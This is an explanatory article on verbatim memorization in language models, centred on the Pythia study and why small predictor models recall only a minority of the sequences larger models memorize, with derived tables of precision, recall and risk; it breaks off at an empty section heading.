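# Why small language models fail to predict which sequences larger models memorize

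## What counts as a memorized sequence, and how a forecast of it is scored

Given the opening of a passage, a language model assigns probabilities to what might come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the millions to many billions of numbers inside it) so that the real continuation becomes more probable. Most of what a model learns this way is general, such as grammar, facts, and the look of a legal contract or a Python script. But when prompted with the opening of a passage from its training data, a model will sometimes continue with the rest word for word, which researchers call memorization. This can expose a phone number or an email address, or reproduce a copyrighted page. The total amount memorized rises fairly regularly with model size, but forecasting which passages a particular model will reproduce is much harder.

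A forecast matters most before the model is trained. Suppose an engineer is about to train a model with billions of parameters, and a small part of the training data is text that the model should not reproduce. The full run is expensive, so the engineer wants a cheap way to predict whether the model will reproduce those passages. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, 2023) introduced the problem in this form. It generously assumes that the engineer has full access to the training data and its order, can save copies of the model during training, and has a budget for substantial testing.

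With that access, the engineer can train a much smaller model on the same data, or train the intended model only part of the way and examine a saved copy, called a checkpoint. Either can serve as the predictor model. The engineer uses the sequences it has memorized as the forecast for the target model, the large one trained to the end.

Biderman and colleagues give two reasons why deleting risky text, though simpler than forecasting memorization, is not enough. Filters for personal information miss some instances, and some text, such as copyrighted material, is worth training on even though the model should not recite it. Removing duplicates from the training data lowers memorization on average, but it does not guarantee that the model won't memorize a particular passage.

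*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a position paper arguing that AI research should study the training process, lists this problem among the field's unsolved questions and notes that the 2023 team judged its own method insufficient.

### The test for one sequence

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Greedy decoding adds the most probable token to the text and repeats, so the same prompt always gives the same output.

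*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string *s* as extractable with *k* tokens of context, or k-extractable, if the training data contains a *k*-token string *p* followed directly by *s*, and the model outputs exactly *s* when prompted with *p* under greedy decoding. In the paper's example, the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model produces "555-6789" when prompted with "My phone number is", the number is extractable with four words of context.

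The definition assumes a tester who has the training text and can prompt the model with the true opening of a sequence. This is close to a worst case, since an outsider would rarely have the right opening. The result also depends on the length of the prompt. Carlini and colleagues tested a 6-billion-parameter model on a sample they had deliberately chosen to include many repeated passages. The model reproduced 33% of the continuations when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450.

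Researchers widely accept an exact greedy match on known training data as evidence of memorization, according to *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). But a model can also match text it has not memorized if the text is easy to guess. Carlini and colleagues gave the same kind of test to GPT-2, an older model family trained on a different dataset, and it completed about 6% of the examples correctly, compared with 40% for a model of similar size that had trained on the source of the examples. GPT-2's correct completions were mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and stock phrases. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) and *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) both point out that models also retain text that exact greedy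 matching does not detect, so a failed match is weaker evidence than a successful one.

Biderman and colleagues give each sequence a memorization score, the share of tokens in the model's continuation that match the training text position by position. The score ranges from 0 for no matches to 1 for an exact match.

score(M, N) = (1/N) × Σ 1[S(j) = G(j)], summed over j = M + 1, …, M + N

M is the length of the prompt and N the length of the continuation. S(j) is the token at position j in the training sequence, G(j) is the token the model generated there, and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. One of their invented examples has the prompt "The patient name is", with whole words standing in for tokens:

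| Position after the prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Jane | Doe | and | she | lives | in | the | United | States | . |
| Model's output | John | Doe | and | he | lives | in | the | United | Kingdom | . |
| Match | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Seven of the ten tokens match, so the score is 0.7. A sequence counts as memorized only if it scores 1, so this one does not count. The score weights every token equally, even though the three misses here are the first name, the pronoun and the country, which are most of what a stranger might want to learn about the patient.

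The score also depends on position. In another of the paper's examples, the training text continues "Billy Bob. They are on trial for tax fraud", and the model produces "Billy Bob. Are they really on trial for tax". Both contain "on trial for tax", but the phrase starts one place later in the output, so none of its words match and the score is 0.3.

### Why the test uses 64 tokens

Applying this test to all of the training text would take too much compute. A forward pass, in which text runs through the model without changing its parameters, takes about a third as much compute as training on the same text. Biderman and colleagues wanted to examine seven checkpoints, and seven full passes at a third each would have taken more than twice as much compute as training the model. Carlini and colleagues had earlier estimated that testing a 6-billion-parameter model on its whole training set would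 take over 30 GPU-years (one GPU-year is one graphics processor running for a year), so they tested samples instead.

The 2023 study tested all the sequences but shortened them. Its models trained on blocks of 2,049 tokens, and the test uses only the first 64 tokens of each block, with the first 32 as the prompt and the next 32 as the target. A sequence counts as memorized if the model reproduces all 32 target tokens exactly, and a model's memorized sequences form its memorized set. Since 64 tokens are about 3% of a block, testing one fully trained model takes roughly 1% of the compute used to train it (again by arithmetic from the one-third figure). But if a model has memorized a paragraph in the middle of a block and not the opening, the test will miss it.

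The choice of 32 tokens is largely arbitrary, as Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) acknowledged when they used the same lengths in *Pythia*. They added that testing every reasonable combination of lengths would take about as much compute as retraining all their models. Carlini and colleagues required 50 matching tokens, on average 127 characters or 25 words. At that ratio, 32 tokens are about 80 characters or 16 words, the length of a short sentence. When Biderman and colleagues doubled the number of tokens that had to match, their forecasting results showed the same pattern.

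### The Pythia models

Researchers comparing what small and large models memorize need models that differ as little as possible except in size. Pythia, a suite that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues released through the research group EleutherAI, comes close. Its eight models have 70 million, 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion, 2.8 billion, 6.9 billion and 12 billion parameters. The team trained them all on the same sequences in the same order, taken from the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text from books, web pages, code and other sources. Each run covered about 300 billion tokens, or about 146 million sequences. The team published 154 checkpoints of each model: one from before training, ten from the first few hundred steps, and the rest at intervals of 1,000 steps.

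Without public data, nobody outside the developer could build the prompts or check the continuations. Every size trained on the same text, so a sequence missing from the small model's memorized set was still in its training data, which might not be true if the datasets differed. Every size also trained on the text in the same order, so researchers know exactly which sequences a checkpoint has covered after any given number of steps, and the list is the same for all sizes. The other suites Biderman and colleagues could have chosen were less suitable. The training data of the GPT-Neo models differed slightly from one size to another, some BLOOM models had only three partly trained checkpoints, and Cerebras-GPT had none.

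Pythia also includes a second set of models in the same eight sizes, trained on a copy of the Pile with near-duplicates removed so that others could check whether a finding depends on repeated text. This copy has only 207 billion tokens, so the models went through it about one and a half times to reach the same 300 billion. Roughly half of the "deduplicated" sequences therefore occurred twice in training, so these models only partly control for repetition.

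The Pythia models differ in learning rate as well as size. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, falls from 0.001 in the 70M model to 0.00012 in the 12B model. Larger models are commonly trained at lower rates, so an engineer's own small and large runs would probably differ in the same way. Still, any gap between a small and a large Pythia model reflects the differences in both size and learning rate.

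### Precision and recall

For every sequence there is a forecast (the predictor model memorized it or did not) and an outcome (the target model memorized it or did not). That gives four cases. The counts below are invented, for a collection of 60,000 sequences:

| | Target model memorized it | Target model did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictor model memorized it** | 285 (correct warnings) | 15 (false alarms) |
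| **Predictor model did not** | 715 (missed memorizations) | 58,985 (correct all-clears) |

Precision is the share of the predictor model's memorized sequences that the target model also memorized, here 285 of 300, or 95%. Recall is the share of the target model's memorized sequences that the predictor model had also memorized, here 285 of 1,000, or 28.5%. The sequences this forecast flags are nearly always memorized by the target model, but it misses most of the sequences that the target model memorizes.

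Recall equals precision times the number of sequences the predictor model memorizes, divided by the number the target model memorizes, here 0.95 × 300 / 1,000. A predictor model that memorizes 30% as many sequences as the target model therefore cannot reach a recall above 30%, even if its precision is perfect.

Accuracy, the share of all forecasts that are correct, would hide this. It is 98.8% in the invented table, but a forecaster who answered "not memorized" every time would score 98.3% without identifying any memorized sequences. Real data are just as lopsided. Biderman and colleagues found that the largest Pythia model memorized 1.62% of its sequences.

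Because memorized sequences are rare, the engineer also learns only a little about a single passage when the predictor model fails to reproduce it. Before any test, a sequence in the invented collection has a 1.7% chance of being memorized by the target model. After the predictor fails to reproduce it, the chance is 1.2% (715 in 59,700).

Biderman and colleagues prioritize recall, and are willing to accept low precision in return, because they consider a missed memorization far worse than a false alarm. After a false alarm, the engineer throws away a cheap model that could have become the final one. After a missed memorization, the engineer pays for the whole run and ends up with a large model that may leak the text in question.

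A forecast that flags every sequence has perfect recall but is useless, because an engineer who followed it would abandon every run. Precision therefore has to stay high enough for a warning to be informative. In the Pythia results, the small models had high precision, and the problem was their low recall.

### What a forecast costs

A forecast is only worth having if it costs much less than the run it is about. The usual estimate of training cost, which Biderman and colleagues adopt, is

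C = 6 × parameters × tokens

with C in floating-point operations, the single additions and multiplications that a processor carries out. The 6 comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Running one token forward through the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, hence 2 operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, hence 4 more. This is also why a forward pass alone costs a third of training. The rule remains in official use: the European Commission (2025) offers it to developers who must estimate their training compute under the EU's AI Act, where it accepts an error of up to 30%.

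Kaplan and colleagues leave out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into the numbers the model works with. Counted their way, the largest Pythia model took about 2 × 10²² operations to train. All eight sizes trained on the same number of tokens, so their relative costs follow directly from their parameter counts. The last column is derived from the published counts:

| Pythia model | Parameters without embeddings | Training cost relative to the 12B model |
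|---|---|---|
| 70M | 19 million | 0.2% |
| 160M | 85 million | 0.8% |
| 410M | 302 million | 2.7% |
| 1.0B | 806 million | 7.1% |
| 1.4B | 1.21 billion | 10.7% |
| 2.8B | 2.52 billion | 22% |
| 6.9B | 6.44 billion | 57% |
| 12B | 11.3 billion | 100% |

With embeddings included, the smallest model's share rises to about 0.6%, and the shares of the largest models barely move.

The engineer can save compute by reducing either factor in the formula, the number of parameters or the amount of training data. Training a model with a tenth of the parameters on all the data takes a tenth of the compute of the full run, as does stopping the full-sized model after a tenth of the data. Biderman and colleagues want useful forecasts to come from test models at least ten times smaller than the target. For the 12B model, the sizes up to 1.0B qualify, and 1.4B is roughly at the limit. Training the 6.9B model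 as a test would already use more than half the compute of the 12B run.

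## How the amount of verbatim memorization grows with model size

Carlini and colleagues found in 2022 that the total amount of text a model memorizes follows fairly simple rules. They studied four GPT-Neo models with 125 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile. Memorization rose with model size, the number of times a text occurred in the training data, and prompt length.

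### The three relations

Most text in a training set occurs only a few times, so a random sample of 50,000 sequences would contain almost none of the heavily repeated text. For a second sample, Carlini and colleagues therefore sorted sequences by duplication count (how often a sequence occurs in the training data) into narrow bins, such as 6 to 8 or 724 to 861, and took 1,000 from each bin. They repeated this for ten sequence lengths from 50 to 500 tokens, which gave roughly 500,000 sequences. A sequence counted as memorized if the model produced its last 50 tokens exactly when prompted with everything before them.

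On this sample, a tenfold increase in model size raised the memorized share by 19 percentage points:

memorized share (%) = constant + 19 × log₁₀(parameters)

This relation is log-linear, meaning that multiplying the model size by a given factor always adds the same amount to the memorized share. Since a tenfold increase adds 19 percentage points, doubling the size adds about 5.7. The line fits the data almost perfectly, with an R² of 99.8%, but it is based on only four models. The trend can't continue indefinitely, because the share can't exceed 100%.

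Larger models are better at guessing text in general, but this does not explain the growth in GPT-Neo. If it did, the larger GPT-2 models, which had not trained on the Pile, would also have done better on these prompts than the smaller ones, and they did not.

The memorized share also rose log-linearly with duplication count and with prompt length. The models rarely reproduced sequences that occurred only a few times, but when given 150 tokens of context, the 2.7-billion-parameter model reproduced 53.6% of those that occurred 100 times.

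The 19-point figure applies to a sample full of repeated text. In a random sample of the Pile, memorization grew much more slowly with model size. Given the first 950 tokens of a 1,000-token sequence, the smallest GPT-Neo model produced the last 50 correctly 4% of the time and the largest 7%. The largest GPT-2 model did so 2% of the time. Any statement about how much a model memorizes should therefore specify the sample and the prompt length.

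Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis on other models. Larger models memorized more in every case, but the amount varied greatly between families. The 3-billion-parameter model in Google's T5 family, which learns by filling in missing words, memorized only 3.5% of the sequences repeated 100 times. Meta's OPT family was trained on a deduplicated dataset that overlaps with the Pile, and its 66-billion-parameter model memorized less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did. Carlini and colleagues could not determine whether careful data preparation had reduced memorization or whether OPT had memorized different text because its training data was slightly different.

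The effect of duplication was less regular. T5 was more likely to memorize sequences that occurred 138 to 158 times than those that occurred 159 to 196 times, because the first group consisted mostly of blank space, which is easy to predict. In another set of models, deduplication cut the memorized share from 3.6% to 1.2% for sequences that had originally occurred fewer than 35 times. It did not help with those that had occurred more than about 100 times, probably because the procedure missed some near-copies.

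### Differences between model families

In a newer study, *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) compared 20 models. They chose six model families with available training data: Pythia, three generations of OLMo (from the Allen Institute for AI), OpenLLaMA (an open reproduction of Meta's Llama) and StarCoder, which was trained only on code. For each family, they drew 300,000 sequences from every domain of its training data, such as legal text or Python code, and applied the same 32-token test as the Pythia study.

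Larger models memorized more in every family. The counts in the table are rounded from those that Chen and colleagues published. The last column and the two OLMo3 totals are derived from the published counts.

| Family | Smallest and largest model tested | Sequences memorized by each | Average increase per doubling of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160M and 12B | 2,300 and 10,600 | 28% |
| OLMo1 | 1B and 7B | 5,800 and 11,300 | 27% |
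| OLMo2 | 1B and 32B | 39,200 and 96,300 | 20% |
| OLMo3 | 7B and 32B | 164,000 and 245,000 | 20% |
| OpenLLaMA | 3B and 13B | 22,900 and 31,400 | 16% |
| StarCoder | 1B and 7B | 427,000 and 525,000 | 8% |

The counts are comparable only within a row, because the families have different numbers of domains and so different sample sizes. As a share of the sample, StarCoder memorized the most, at nearly 10%, and OLMo1 the least. The shares differed by up to a factor of 100 between families, far more than they differed between model sizes within any one family. It is therefore hard to estimate how much a model has memorized from its parameter count alone.

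Chen and colleagues found that OLMo3 memorized a smaller share of the tested sequences than the older OLMo2, at both 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Assuming every domain supplied its full 300,000 sequences, the rates at 7 billion parameters were roughly 1.1% for OLMo3 and 1.4% for OLMo2, and at 32 billion they were 1.7% and 2.3%. They attribute the drop to OLMo3's larger training set of about 6 trillion tokens. But they tested each generation on its own training data, so part of the difference may come from the texts.

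*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, which covered about 200 books, found that the amount of memorization depended on the model family, the model size and the book. Researchers have also extracted book text from deployed commercial models.

### Repetition and the size of the training set

Model families differ in data, architecture and training method at once, so comparing them cannot show which of these matters. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained a suite of models to separate some of the causes. The eight core models cover every combination of two sizes (1 billion and 8 billion parameters), two amounts of training data (100 billion and 500 billion tokens) and two versions of the data. One version is ordinary web text, and the other adds passages from books, biographies, chats and test questions.

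Wei and colleagues randomly chose how many times to insert each text, using 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 for most types of text. Random assignment separates the effect of repetition from that of simplicity. The two are hard to distinguish in ordinary training data because the most repeated texts, such as software licences, are often also the simplest. The inserted text made up only 0.08% of the smaller training set, too little to harm the models' general performance.

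With the same text and number of copies, the 8B model memorized more than the 1B model on all the tasks, and its memorization became measurable with fewer copies. This confirms that larger models memorize more, but two sizes are not enough to show the shape of the growth curve.

Unlike larger model size, more training data reduced memorization. With the same number of copies, the 8B model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than the one trained on 100 billion on nearly every task. Wei and colleagues call this dilution. Dilution makes Chen and colleagues' explanation for OLMo3 more plausible, but it also complicates any comparison between a small trial run and a large final one. If the engineer trains the small model on less data, the sensitive text will be less diluted in the trial than in the final run, which partly offsets the effect of the smaller size.

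The timing of the copies also mattered. In a further set of 1B models, Wei and colleagues inserted the texts during only part of training. When all the copies came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them. When they all came in the last quarter, it memorized more than a model that had seen them spread over the whole run. So two models of the same size, trained on the same text in a different order, can memorize different amounts.

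### How much a model can store

Size also limits how much information a model can hold about its training data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this limit by training small models on random sequences of tokens. Random data contains no grammar or facts to learn, so a model can only get better at predicting it by storing the sequences themselves. The amount of information in the data is also known exactly, since a token drawn at random from *V* possibilities carries log₂ *V* bits. The rest of the calculation is a subtraction:

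stored bits = bits in the data − bits still needed to write out the data with the model's help

The second term comes from the probabilities the model assigns. A token needs no further bits if the model gives it a probability of 1, and three if the model gives it a probability of 1/8.

As Morris and colleagues enlarged the dataset, the amount their models stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. If the figure held at larger sizes, a model with 12 billion parameters could store about 43 billion bits, or 5.4 gigabytes, compared with the Pile's 825 gigabytes. That is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the paper's table of capacities has 6.9 million parameters.

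*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes similar experiments in which the models had to memorize random labels. Capacity again grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, but at only about 0.8 bits per parameter. The proportional growth is therefore better supported than any particular number of bits per parameter.

Neither figure can be converted into a number of memorized passages, because a model trained on real text also uses its capacity for general patterns. Morris and colleagues found that once their models were full, further data made them store less about individual examples and generalize more. In the Pythia models, the number of passages a model can recite grows much more slowly than its capacity, which grows in proportion to its parameter count.

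### The totals for Pythia

All the Pythia models trained on the same sequences in the same order, so their totals show the effect of size more cleanly than a comparison between families could. Biderman and colleagues state the share for the 12B model, 1.62%, and plot the others in a chart. Those others can also be worked out from the precision and recall that they published for each size: a smaller model's share is 1.62% × recall / precision. All the figures below except the 1.62% are derived, with the last column based on 146 million sequences:

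| Pythia model | Share of sequences memorized | Number of sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.33% | 0.49 million |
| 160M | 0.49% | 0.72 million |
| 410M | 0.69% | 1.01 million |
| 1.0B | 0.89% | 1.30 million |
| 1.4B | 0.97% | 1.42 million |
| 2.8B | 1.17% | 1.71 million |
| 6.9B | 1.46% | 2.13 million |
| 12B | 1.62% | 2.37 million |

The 12B model has about 170 times as many parameters as the 70M model and memorized nearly five times as many sequences. The growth is smooth enough to forecast roughly from small models. Between the 70M and 1.0B models, the share of sequences memorized rises by about 0.48 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Extending that line to 12 billion parameters gives a forecast of 1.4%, not far below the actual 1.62%.

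The predicted amount of memorization in a larger model depends on which curve is extended from the smaller ones. Carlini and colleagues fitted a line in which each doubling of model size adds a fixed number of percentage points. Chen and colleagues used logarithmic scales for both size and memorization, so a straight line on their plot means that each doubling multiplies the share memorized by a fixed factor. Extending this second line from the same two Pythia models gives 2.2%, which is too high. Actual growth falls between the two predictions, closer to the first.

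How fast memorization grows with model size also depends on how many tokens must match. When Biderman and colleagues required 64 matching tokens instead of 32, the 12B model memorized almost seven times as many sequences as the 70M model (again derived from precision and recall). Growth is also smoother in some versions than in others. In the suite trained on deduplicated data, the 1.4B model memorized only about 1% more sequences than the 1.0B model. In Chen and colleagues' sample, the ordinary 12B model memorized only about 1% more than the 6.9B model, compared with 11% more in the table above. Their sample gave each source in the Pile equal weight, and code from GitHub made up 79% of what the 12B model memorized in it.

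Even an exact forecast of the total would not show which sequences the larger model memorizes. The 12B model memorized at least 1.1 million sequences that the 1.0B model had not, since that is the difference between their totals. Those sequences are among the nearly 145 million that the 1.0B model failed to reproduce, but the growth curve does not identify them. It also doesn't show whether the 12B model memorized the same 1.3 million sequences as the smaller one. If the engineer knows nothing else about a passage, the total gives only the average chance that it was memorized, about 1 in 62.

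## What a small model's memorized set says about a larger model's

The totals don't show whether the 12B Pythia model memorized the same text as the smaller models plus more, or mostly different text. To find out, Biderman and colleagues compared the models sequence by sequence. They identified memorized sequences with the 64-token test, then used those memorized by each of the seven smaller fully trained models to predict which ones the 12B model had memorized.

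The precision and recall below are theirs. The last column is arithmetic from those two figures.

| Predictor model | Precision | Recall | Size of its memorized set relative to the 12B model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.956 | 0.197 | 0.206 |
| 160M | 0.948 | 0.289 | 0.305 |
| 410M | 0.940 | 0.401 | 0.427 |
| 1.0B | 0.931 | 0.512 | 0.550 |
| 1.4B | 0.926 | 0.554 | 0.598 |
| 2.8B | 0.909 | 0.658 | 0.724 |
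| 6.9B | 0.884 | 0.795 | 0.899 |

The 12B model memorized 95.6% of the sequences that the 70M model memorized, compared with 1.62% of all sequences. The overlap is 59 times what would be expected by chance.

Recall is much worse. Developers typically use small models to predict the behaviour of models ten to a hundred times larger. The 1.4B model, roughly a tenth the size of the 12B model, misses 45% of what the 12B model memorized. A model a hundred times smaller than the 12B model would fall between the 70M and 160M models, which miss 80% and 71%. Even the 6.9B model, which takes more than half as much compute to train as the 12B model, misses about a fifth. Biderman and colleagues conclude that a small model's failure to memorize a sequence is no strong guarantee that a larger model won't memorize it, and they recommend against using small models to predict what larger ones memorize.

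### The ceiling on recall

The low recall has a simple cause, which a little algebra brings out. Let S be the number of sequences the small model memorized, L the number the large model memorized, and B the number that both memorized. Then

recall = B / L = (B / S) × (S / L) = precision × (S / L)

Dividing recall by precision gives the size of the smaller model's memorized set as a fraction of the larger model's. For the 70M and 12B models, this is 0.197 / 0.956 = 0.206. If the 12B model had memorized every sequence in the 70M model's set, precision would be 1 but recall would be only 0.206, which is 0.009 above its actual value.

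The 70M model memorized about 487,000 sequences. The 12B model memorized 466,000 of these and another 1.9 million. As a prediction of what the 12B model memorized, the 70M model's set is therefore nearly all correct, but it misses most of the sequences. These counts are calculated from a total of 146 million sequences.

Set size matters less as the predictor gets larger. The 1.4B model's recall is 0.446 short of perfect, and 0.402 of that would remain even if the 12B model had memorized every sequence the 1.4B model did. The 6.9B model's shortfall is 0.205, and set size accounts for 0.101 of it. The other half arises because the 6.9B model memorized about 247,000 sequences that the 12B model did not. At the sizes an engineer could afford to train as a test, though, most of the shortfall comes from how little the predictor memorizes.

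Memorization rates in an earlier version of Biderman and colleagues' paper provide a check on the set sizes. From the 70M model up to the 6.9B model, the rates are 0.31%, 0.47%, 0.66%, 0.85%, 0.93%, 1.14% and 1.45%. All are slightly lower than the shares derived earlier from precision and recall, by about 7% for the smallest model and less than 1% for the largest. The two sets of figures can't come from exactly the same counts, because 0.31% is only 19.1% of 1.62%, which would limit the 70M model's recall to 19.1%, below the reported 19.7%. The differences are too small to change the argument.

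The same list gives 1.26% for the 12B model, which would mean it memorized less than the 6.9B model. This is probably 1.62% with two digits swapped, because the 6.9B model's printed rate, precision and recall together imply 1.61% for the 12B model.

The ceiling depends only on how many sequences each model memorized, so it can be calculated even for model families in which nobody has compared the sets sequence by sequence. The counts that Chen and colleagues published give a recall ceiling of 0.41 when OLMo2 1B predicts OLMo2 32B, 0.73 when OpenLLaMA 3B predicts OpenLLaMA 13B, and 0.81 when StarCoder 1B predicts StarCoder 7B. The ceiling for Pythia 1.0B predicting Pythia 6.9B is 0.61. Actual recall would be lower wherever precision is below 1. These ceilings suggest that small models may predict better in families where memorization grows slowly with size, so the Pythia recall figures should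 not be applied unchanged to other families.

### Why the correlation falls as the size gap widens

Biderman and colleagues also calculated the correlation between the memorized sets of each pair of models. The correlation dropped sharply as the size gap to the 12B model grew, and they attributed the small models' poor predictive power to these low correlations.

A correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they are unrelated. When both outcomes are rare, as here, it is approximately

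correlation ≈ √(precision × recall)

The paper shows its correlations as a diagram, but the standard correlation coefficient can be calculated from the published numbers. It is 0.84 between the 6.9B and 12B models, 0.71 between the 1.4B and 12B models, and 0.43 between the 70M and 12B models.

Two sets of very different sizes cannot have a high correlation, even if one lies wholly inside the other. If the 12B model had memorized everything the 70M model did, their correlation would be 0.45, so the actual 0.43 does not show that they memorized largely different text. For the 6.9B model, the same assumption gives 0.95, compared with an actual 0.84. The correlation with the 12B model is therefore lower for smaller models mainly because they memorize fewer sequences.

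Precision, the other measure of agreement, rises as the size gap widens (0.884 for the 6.9B model, 0.956 for the 70M model), even though the 6.9B model is much more like the 12B model. This is probably because the 70M model memorizes only the easiest sequences, which almost any larger model will also memorize. The 6.9B model's set also includes many borderline sequences, and one mismatched token among the 32 means a sequence doesn't count as memorized.

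A rough calculation supports this. If each model's memorized set contained the next smaller model's, which is only approximately true, the 12B model would have memorized 93% of the sequences that the 160M model added to the 70M model's set, but only 78% of those that the 6.9B model added to the 2.8B model's. For the steps in between, the share falls steadily from 92% to 83%.

It is unclear how many of the borderline disagreements are related to model size. Two 12B models trained on the same data from different random starting values would presumably also disagree about some sequences, but the comparison did not include such a pair. The 11.6% of the 6.9B model's set that the 12B model failed to memorize could therefore reflect the difference in size, chance, or both. Chen and colleagues found signs of chance in their own comparison of model families. Memorized sequences tended to consist of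 more frequent tokens, but the models also memorized some sequences made up of rare tokens and failed to memorize some made up of frequent ones.

The shared training order is a less likely explanation for the overlap. When Biderman and colleagues released the Pythia suite, they reported that a sequence's position in the training data did not affect whether the models memorized it. If models mainly memorized the most recent training data, the shared order alone would make their memorized sets overlap on late sequences.

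### What a test result says about one passage

For an engineer with a particular passage in mind, the useful quantity is the chance that the target model will memorize it, given the result from the predictor. If the predictor memorized the passage, that chance is the precision. If it did not, the chance is

risk = base rate × (1 − recall) / (1 − share memorized by the predictor)

The risk is the share of all sequences that the target memorized and the predictor missed, divided by the share that the predictor did not memorize. Because the second share is above 98% for every Pythia model, the risk is very close to the base rate multiplied by (1 − recall). For the 70M model, it is 1.62% × 0.803 / 0.9967, or 1.31%.

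The two right-hand columns below are arithmetic from the 1.62% base rate and the published precision and recall.

| Predictor model | Chance that 12B memorizes the sequence if the predictor did | Chance if the predictor did not | The same chance as odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 1.62% | 1 in 62 |
| 70M | 95.6% | 1.31% | 1 in 77 |
| 160M | 94.8% | 1.16% | 1 in 86 |
| 410M | 94.0% | 0.98% | 1 in 102 |
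| 1.0B | 93.1% | 0.80% | 1 in 125 |
| 1.4B | 92.6% | 0.73% | 1 in 137 |
| 2.8B | 90.9% | 0.56% | 1 in 178 |
| 6.9B | 88.4% | 0.34% | 1 in 297 |

If the 70M model reproduces a passage, the 12B model almost certainly will too, and the engineer learns this for less than 1% of the cost of the full run. If the 70M model doesn't reproduce it, the risk that the 12B model will drops only from 1.62% to 1.31%. A negative result from the 1.0B model cuts the risk by about half, and even one from the 6.9B model leaves about a fifth of it.

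An engineer usually has more than one passage to protect, so a remaining risk of 1.31% per passage accumulates. For 100 passages that are typical of the training data and independent of one another, the chance that the 12B model memorizes at least one is about 80% with no test. If the 70M model fails to reproduce any of them, the chance is still 73%. It falls to 52% if the 1.4B model reproduces none, and to 29% if the 6.9B model reproduces none.

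These risks are averages over all the training data, and Biderman and colleagues did not account for the sequences' content. A private phone number that occurs once is much less likely to be memorized than a software licence that occurs thousands of times, so its risk starts well below 1.62%. But the small models also seem to be worse predictors of memorization when the text is rare.

*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) sorts the sequences memorized by the deduplicated Pythia models into three groups. One group contains text with at least six duplicates in the training data, and another contains simple repeating or counting patterns. The third, called recollection, contains everything else and is the most likely to include private details. Recollection made up 4.49% of what the 70M model memorized and 11.34% of what the 12B model memorized.

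Given those shares and the sizes of the two sets, the 12B model recollected about eleven times as many sequences as the 70M model. The 70M model's recall for recollected sequences therefore cannot exceed about 9%, whatever its precision, compared with a limit of 22% for all text in the deduplicated suite. The 9% limit is only a rough guide to private information, because the recollected text included many legal and religious passages and patterned code.

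The 95.6% precision may also be too high for the rare cases in which a small model recites something unusual. Heavily duplicated text made up most of the memorized sequences at every model size that Prashanth and colleagues examined, and some matches may not require memorization at all. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) compared exact reproduction with a stricter measure that discounts common continuations, and its results suggest that most of the reproduced text was statistically common rather than truly memorized. Two models that have both learned to continue a common phrase will agree on it, which raises precision. Precision for the unusual cases alone can't be calculated from the published totals.

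### Stricter matching and deduplicated data

Biderman and colleagues repeated the comparison in two ways. First, they required 64 matching tokens instead of 32, to check whether the shorter test had affected the result. A 32-token test treats all exact matches alike, even though one model may produce a wrong token right afterward and another may keep matching for pages. Second, they used the suite trained on deduplicated data, with the deduplicated 12B model as the target.

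| Predictor model | Recall, original test | Recall, twice as many matching tokens | Recall, deduplicated suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.197 | 0.140 | 0.218 |
| 160M | 0.289 | 0.222 | 0.304 |
| 410M | 0.401 | 0.334 | 0.422 |
| 1.0B | 0.512 | 0.451 | 0.531 |
| 1.4B | 0.554 | 0.497 | 0.535 |
| 2.8B | 0.658 | 0.611 | 0.675 |
| 6.9B | 0.795 | 0.775 | 0.807 |

Precision hardly changed. It ranged from 0.872 to 0.949 with the longer match and from 0.891 to 0.952 in the deduplicated suite. The smallest model again had the highest precision in both cases.

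Doubling the required match lowered recall at every size, and most for the small models, because their memorized sets shrank proportionally more. All models memorize fewer sequences when the continuation is longer, as *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) also found with the deduplicated suite. The 70M model's set shrank from 20.6% to 14.8% of the 12B model's, which lowered its maximum possible recall by almost exactly as much as its recall fell. For long passages, such as pages from a book, a small model is therefore likely to miss even more than the original table indicates.

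In the deduplicated suite, recall was within about 0.02 of the original figure at every size. This agreement is reassuring because each figure comes from a single training run, and the two suites were trained on somewhat different data. The one irregularity is that the deduplicated 1.4B model's recall was barely higher than the 1.0B model's, at 0.535 against 0.531. Set size explains this too, since the 1.4B model memorized only about 1% more sequences than the 1.0B model.

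The result for the deduplicated 160M model needs some care because Prashanth and colleagues left that model out of their own analysis. Its memorization data behaved like an outlier, and they could not tell whether this was a data error or a real effect. Its recall of 0.304 lies between those of the neighbouring models, so the anomaly does not show up in this comparison.

Both checks use only Pythia models. The deduplicated models have the same sizes as the originals and were trained on text from the same collection. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not hold for models trained on other data or with other settings.

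### Whether the additional memorization is "emergent"

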